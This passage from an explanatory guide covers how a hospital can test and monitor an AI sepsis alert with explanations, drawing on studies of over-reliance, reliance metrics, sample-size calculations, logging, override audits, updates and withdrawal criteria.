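The researchers also compared the 15 people in the question group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions, usually beginning with the most important inputs and then exploring what would happen if individual inputs changed. Both groups rated these what-if answers the least useful, so a designer who used ratings to decide what to cut might remove one of the most instructive kinds of answer.

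The result calls for caution, partly because the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, including people who justified their final answers with a meaningless input called "Work Life Balance". They meant to screen out inattentive people, but someone who relies on a meaningless input has also misunderstood the model, so the check may have removed some of the people whose poor understanding the study set out to measure. An earlier trial with 80 computer science students used data on diabetes, but the researchers abandoned it partly because the students struggled with the medical terms. Doctors would know the terms, but the experiment can't show how they would perform.

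Understanding a model better doesn't necessarily protect people from its mistakes. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had about 300 people decide on loan applications with an AI's advice. People who used a conversational interface understood the AI better and trusted it more than people who used a dashboard of explanations. But both groups over-relied on the AI, and the over-reliance was worse when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that both interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding. Someone who gets clear answers to several questions may feel that they have checked the advice, even if none of the answers could have exposed an error.

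*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, tested people closer to the real work. The 134 participants were managers from manufacturing and related industries, and each used either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. The chatbot used GPT-4o with a fixed set of functions that could read factory data but not change it. Both groups completed three tasks of increasing difficulty using the same simulated data on machines, alarms and maintenance. The table shows average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

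| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93.3 | 85.7 |
| Middle | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| Hardest | 47.0 | 50.2 |

Overall accuracy was about the same with the chatbot (75.6) and the dashboard (73.0; p = .19). Accuracy was higher with the chatbot on the easiest task, but not on the hardest. Managers found the work less demanding with the chatbot, but this benefit shrank by more than half from the easiest task to the hardest. The chatbot saved time mainly on the less demanding tasks, and managers were no more willing to base a decision on it alone.

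Figliè and colleagues had expected something like this. A chatbot finds a single fact quickly, but comparing several facts means scrolling back through old replies or remembering them, whereas a dashboard keeps them all in view. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may account for some of the change. The experiment also tested access to data, and the managers had no AI recommendation to accept or reject.

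The researchers recommend combining conversation with a visual display. On the sepsis ward, the alert and a chart of the patient's recent readings should stay on the screen while the doctor asks questions. The chart should mark the time of the lactate sample. Each reply can then highlight the reading it refers to, so the doctor can check the answer without leaving the conversation.

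## How to test the system before and during use

A sepsis system can have a calibrated score, a clear alert and a well-designed dialogue and still lead doctors to worse decisions, so a hospital has to test its effect on decisions separately. The hospital should run the cheaper tests first, to avoid recruiting 60 doctors to judge explanations that don't match the model. The table lists five tests in order. The thresholds are examples, and a hospital should set its own before it sees any results.

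| Test | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations match the computation | In at least 95% of 300 past cases, setting the main named input to its average moves the score more than doing the same to any unnamed input; every displayed number matches the record | The software explains a false score as fluently as the real one |
| Confidence matches outcomes | In each band of scores, with at least 400 patients per band, the observed rate of sepsis is within five points of the stated risk | The highest scores are all too high |
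| Answers arrive in time under load | At twice the traffic of the busiest hour, 99% of alerts appear complete within two seconds | The average is fast, but some explanations appear after the doctor has acted |
| Users understand the explanations | At least 27 of 30 doctors can state what the 40% means, what the score leaves out and what to do about the old lactate | Doctors read 40% as the chance that antibiotics will help |
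| Decisions improve | Compared with the same advice unexplained, the total cost of errors falls, and over-reliance rises by no more than a margin set in advance | Accuracy stays level while people follow more wrong advice |

The hospital can run the first two tests on past records, or on current patients with the scores hidden from doctors. Engineers can run the third by replaying a recorded busy hour at double speed. They should also switch off the language model, if there is one, and confirm that the basic alert still appears. The fourth test needs questions with right answers, because doctors who misread the 40% will still report that they understand it.

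The fifth test is expensive, so *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes two calculations that indicate in advance whether it is worth running. The first uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the details of each case than by taking the same action every time. If the difference is small, no explanation can help much. For the second, researchers ask people to decide without explanations and estimate how much of that possible gain those people already achieve. Both calculations can give a missed case more weight than a needless treatment.

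Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people hadn't already worked out, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did badly unaided. Heat maps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 points, but heat maps of random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the content, such as a prompt to read more closely. A hospital testing explanations on simulated patients could include a group that gets an equally long explanation with no useful content.

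### Why satisfaction and trust are poor measures

Surveys are cheap, and people usually like explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong a quarter of the time, and explained it with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or pictures of similar meals.

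Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted the AI more with them. When the AI was wrong, however, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the pictures, so a team that chose by survey would have picked the version that let more of the AI's errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version in which 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. People did equally well with both kinds of explanation, and this time they preferred the pictures. Predicting a system's output is a fair test of whether people understand the system, but that test would not have shown which explanation helped them catch errors.

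In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on the AI explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, so a low rating may come from the most careful users. Confidence is no better a guide. In a study with visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but adding an explanation only made them more confident.

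To find out whether explanations improve decisions, the hospital has to record what people do when the advice is right and, separately, what they do when it is wrong. Surveys are still useful for finding confusing wording or irritating pop-ups.

### What equal accuracy can hide

Suppose two groups of doctors each decide 100 cases with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 80 of them. One group sees only the advice, and the other also sees explanations. These are invented results:

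| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 8 = 84 | 79 + 5 = 84 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 75% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 1.25% |

The explanations led doctors to accept three more right recommendations and three more wrong ones. Because these changes cancel out, accuracy is 84% in both groups and does not show the effect.

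Whether that matters depends on the consequences of each type of error. Suppose each wrong recommendation is to leave a patient with sepsis untreated, and each rejection of correct advice leads to a needless treatment. Since the ward counts a missed case as four times as bad as a needless treatment, the total harm is 4 × 12 + 4 = 52 without explanations and 4 × 15 + 1 = 61 with them, an increase of 17%. If instead wrong advice led to needless treatment and rejecting correct advice led to missed cases, the total would fall from 28 to 19. The hospital therefore has to record the type of each error as well as the number of errors.

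*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment where 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with reasons for each.

People with the fuller display made the correct decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the other group. They followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6% against 56.2%). They did better because they agreed more with an AI that was usually right. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%, higher than any group achieved, so a display that led people to accept advice without thinking could score well on a test that measured only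 accuracy.

People with the fuller display followed about seven more right recommendations and two more wrong ones per 100 decisions. If following a wrong recommendation counts four times as much as following a right one, as on the sepsis ward, that would be slightly worse than no change. However, the evidence on wrong advice is weak, because the differences across the study's four groups could be due to chance (p = .22).

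### Choosing a measure of reliance

Researchers don't agree on how to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches:

- The traditional view, in ten studies, measures over-reliance and under-reliance from people's final decisions alone.
- The appropriateness view, also in ten, asks people to decide before they see the advice and counts only the cases where they and the AI disagreed.
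- The dominance view, in two, also starts with people's own decisions but classifies every combination of first decision, advice and final decision as beneficial or detrimental.

The appropriateness view has two main measures, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives formulas for both. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

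Suppose the doctors without explanations had recorded a first judgment before seeing the advice. On the 80 cases with right advice, they were wrong at first in 24 and corrected 20 of those, so their relative AI reliance is 83%. On the 20 cases with wrong advice, they were right at first in 12 and kept their answer in 8 of those, so their relative self-reliance is 67%. In the remaining 8 of those 20 cases, they had already made the same mistake as the AI. The traditional measure counts these cases as over-reliance, although the advice didn't cause the mistakes.

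An appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis defines over-reliance in yet another way, as the number of correct initial decisions that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. By this definition, the same doctors whose over-reliance is 60% on the traditional measure have a rate of 4 out of 36, or 11%. Anyone comparing two products should ask for the counts behind the percentages.

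The appropriateness measures show more clearly what the advice changed, but they require asking people for a first judgment, which can change how they use the advice. If doctors on the ward will see the alert at once, participants in the main test should too. A separate group that decides the same cases without AI can show how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

Splitting the results also helps designers choose a remedy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely and losses caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Teaching people how accurate the system is overall might fix the first problem, but to tell good advice from bad, they need something they can check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), for example, people given suggestions on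 difficult questions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong. Making those people more sceptical overall would have caused them to miss many right answers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which some kinds of AI help were the most useful when the AI was right but also the most harmful when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't rise. Showing only the search results and evidence was the one kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. With only overall scores, the designers would have had little idea why the other versions failed.

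### How many decisions a study needs

In the worked comparison, doctors followed 12 of 20 wrong recommendations in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only cases with wrong advice provide evidence about over-reliance, and a good system produces few of them.

Suppose a hospital hopes that a new display will reduce over-reliance from 60% to 45%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong-advice decisions it needs in each group is

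n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.45. The result is about 170. If the AI is wrong one time in five, each group has to decide 850 cases. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many.

This formula assumes that every decision is independent, but one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. To allow for that, researchers multiply the result by

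1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong-advice decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.1 and 50 cases each, ten of them with wrong advice, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs 323 wrong-advice decisions, or 33 doctors. With 20 cases each, it needs 56 doctors but fewer cases in total (1,120 instead of 1,650).

The test cases also have to vary. Mishra and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between people after allowing for the other factors, but large differences between car listings. If a hospital tested every doctor on the same four wrong recommendations, the results might hold only for those four cases.

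A small pilot helps estimate how many participants a test needs, because the number varies greatly between tasks. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) used results from two datasets to estimate that a comparison of six conditions would need 154 participants for a dataset on credit and 22,395 for the other. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 194 papers on user studies did not justify their sample size and 26 did. Those 26 had larger samples.

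### How laboratory tests mislead

To collect enough decisions, researchers often give people dozens of similar cases in one sitting. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested whether this causes over-reliance. They asked 47 people to identify the occupations of people described in 50 short biographies, with help from an AI that was wrong on one in every five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, and others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Only some participants in each group saw explanations.

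Over-reliance generally rose through the series, by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five biographies, while people spent less and less time on each one. Short sessions did not clearly reduce over-reliance. The participants found ten sessions annoying, so short sessions may not have been any less tiring. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it, however the work is arranged. The study had about 12 people in each combination and did not settle the question. A hospital can at least put the cases in random order and report over-reliance separately for the early and late ones.

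The AI also makes more errors in laboratory tests than in practice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people become worse at catching a system's errors as it gets more accurate. A doctor who sees the AI fail in every fifth case may stay more alert than one who sees it fail once a month. But a realistic error rate would make most studies too large to run. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, a study that needed 170 wrong recommendations per group would need 8,500 cases per group. The practical answer is to include extra errors in the test, assume that over-reliance could be worse in real use, and keep measuring it after launch.

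The proportion of sick patients also matters. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists reread 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme. Half the women had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
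| Test list, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test list, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became quicker to suspect one. They were not the original radiologists and could not see earlier images or the women's histories, so the mix of patients may not explain the whole difference. Still, the test alone would have given a poor estimate of performance in real screening. It might also have misrepresented the AI's effect, because the radiologists' results moved towards those of an AI set up for ordinary screening.

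Most participants in reliance studies have nothing at stake. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or online workers, and in seven the AI was simulated. A doctor worried about a patient might check the AI's advice more carefully, or have no time to check it. The final test should therefore use the ward's own doctors, realistic records and the usual interruptions. Observers should not ask the doctors to think aloud, because describing their reasoning may make them examine the explanations more carefully. This may be why most of the 11 people whom Buçinca and colleagues asked to think aloud preferred the pictures, as in the prediction task.

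### What to log

After launch, the hospital needs a record from which someone can reconstruct exactly what the doctor saw. Saving the score and a link to the patient's file is not enough. If the laboratory later corrects the lactate from 3.4 to 2.4, rerunning the model on that file will no longer give 40%. For each alert, the log should contain:

- the versions of the model, the alert threshold, the explanation software and any language model, including its instructions
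- every input, with its source, the time it describes and the time it reached the system, and a label on any value the software filled in
- the score and the explanation exactly as they appeared, with the times at which they appeared and the doctor opened them
- each question the doctor asked, how the system interpreted it, the calculation it ran and the reply
- what the doctor did, when, and any reason given
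- the patient's later test results and diagnosis

Once a month, someone who wasn't on the ward should pick an alert at random and try to reconstruct the exchange from the log, which will soon reveal anything missing. The log contains sensitive information about patients and staff, so the hospital should limit access to it and tell doctors what it records.

Logs may also provide early signs of over-reliance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded 77 people's clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. People who let more errors through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole passages and keep returning to the chatbot. Some hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information. A long dialogue therefore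 does not prove that a doctor checked the advice. Opening a panel does not prove it either, since *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who looked at information that exposed an error and still missed it. These patterns can suggest which exchanges to review, but they are too indirect for judging individual doctors.

### Watching overrides

Hospitals often track how many alerts doctors dismiss, but that number alone doesn't show whether they dismissed the right ones. In an extreme example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its advice. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow.

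The hospital therefore has to compare dismissals with outcomes. Doctors should dismiss fewer alerts for patients who have sepsis than for those who don't. These invented figures cover two months with 200 alerts each:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, patient had sepsis | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Dismissed, patient did not have sepsis | 72 of 120 (60%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
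| All dismissed | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The overall rate is the same, but in the second month the doctors' choices were no better than chance, and they dismissed four times as many alerts for patients with sepsis. The cause may be a rush of admissions or a misleading new explanation.

Outcomes can be hard to establish because early treatment may hide what would have happened without it. A few clinicians should review a random sample of records without seeing the score. The sample should include patients who never triggered an alert, because the dismissal rate doesn't count patients the system missed.

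*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports recommendations that clinicians give a reason when they override a system, that hospitals audit the records regularly, and that a second person check high-risk decisions. But asking for a reason only after an override makes it easier to accept the system's advice than to reject it. Giving a reason should therefore take one tap, and the hospital could also ask for one after a random sample of acceptances.

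### After an update

An update can make a system more accurate overall but still introduce errors that its users don't expect. Suppose the old model was right in 800 of 1,000 test cases and the new one is right in 850. The update may have corrected 90 old errors and introduced 40 new ones in cases where doctors have learned to trust the system. Engineers should run both versions on the same cases, list every recommendation that changed, and have clinicians look for a pattern among the new errors.

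The hospital should repeat the tests of faithfulness, calibration and speed after every change to the model. It should repeat the test of understanding if the wording or layout changes, and the decision test if the explanations work differently or the errors affect a new group of patients. Changes elsewhere, such as a supplier replacing the language model or the laboratory buying a different analyser, can have the same effect as a new model. The new version should first run alongside the old one with its output hidden, and the hospital should keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

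### When to withdraw explanations or the system

If the explanations fail but the scores remain accurate, the hospital can remove the explanations and keep the alert. It should do so if the stated reasons no longer match the model, or if doctors follow more wrong advice with explanations than without them and the harm outweighs the benefit. Facts taken directly from the record, such as the age of the lactate result, should stay on the screen.

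If the scores themselves are unreliable, the hospital must withdraw the alert too. When the problem affects only one group, such as patients with liver disease, it can withhold the score for that group. The hospital should switch off the whole system if it cannot tell which patients are affected, or if data from one patient appear in another's alert.

Ordinary variation will sometimes look like a failure. A hospital that tests one measure every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A single poor result should therefore lead to a review, and the hospital should withdraw the system if fresh data show a second one. Mixed-up patient data or a serious injury linked to the system justifies switching it off at once.

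The hospital should decide before launch who can turn off the sepsis alerts at night. Staff also need an on-screen notice that the alerts are off and a practised routine for checking patients without them. Otherwise, doctors and nurses who have worked with the system for a year may take the absence of alerts to mean that nobody is at risk.
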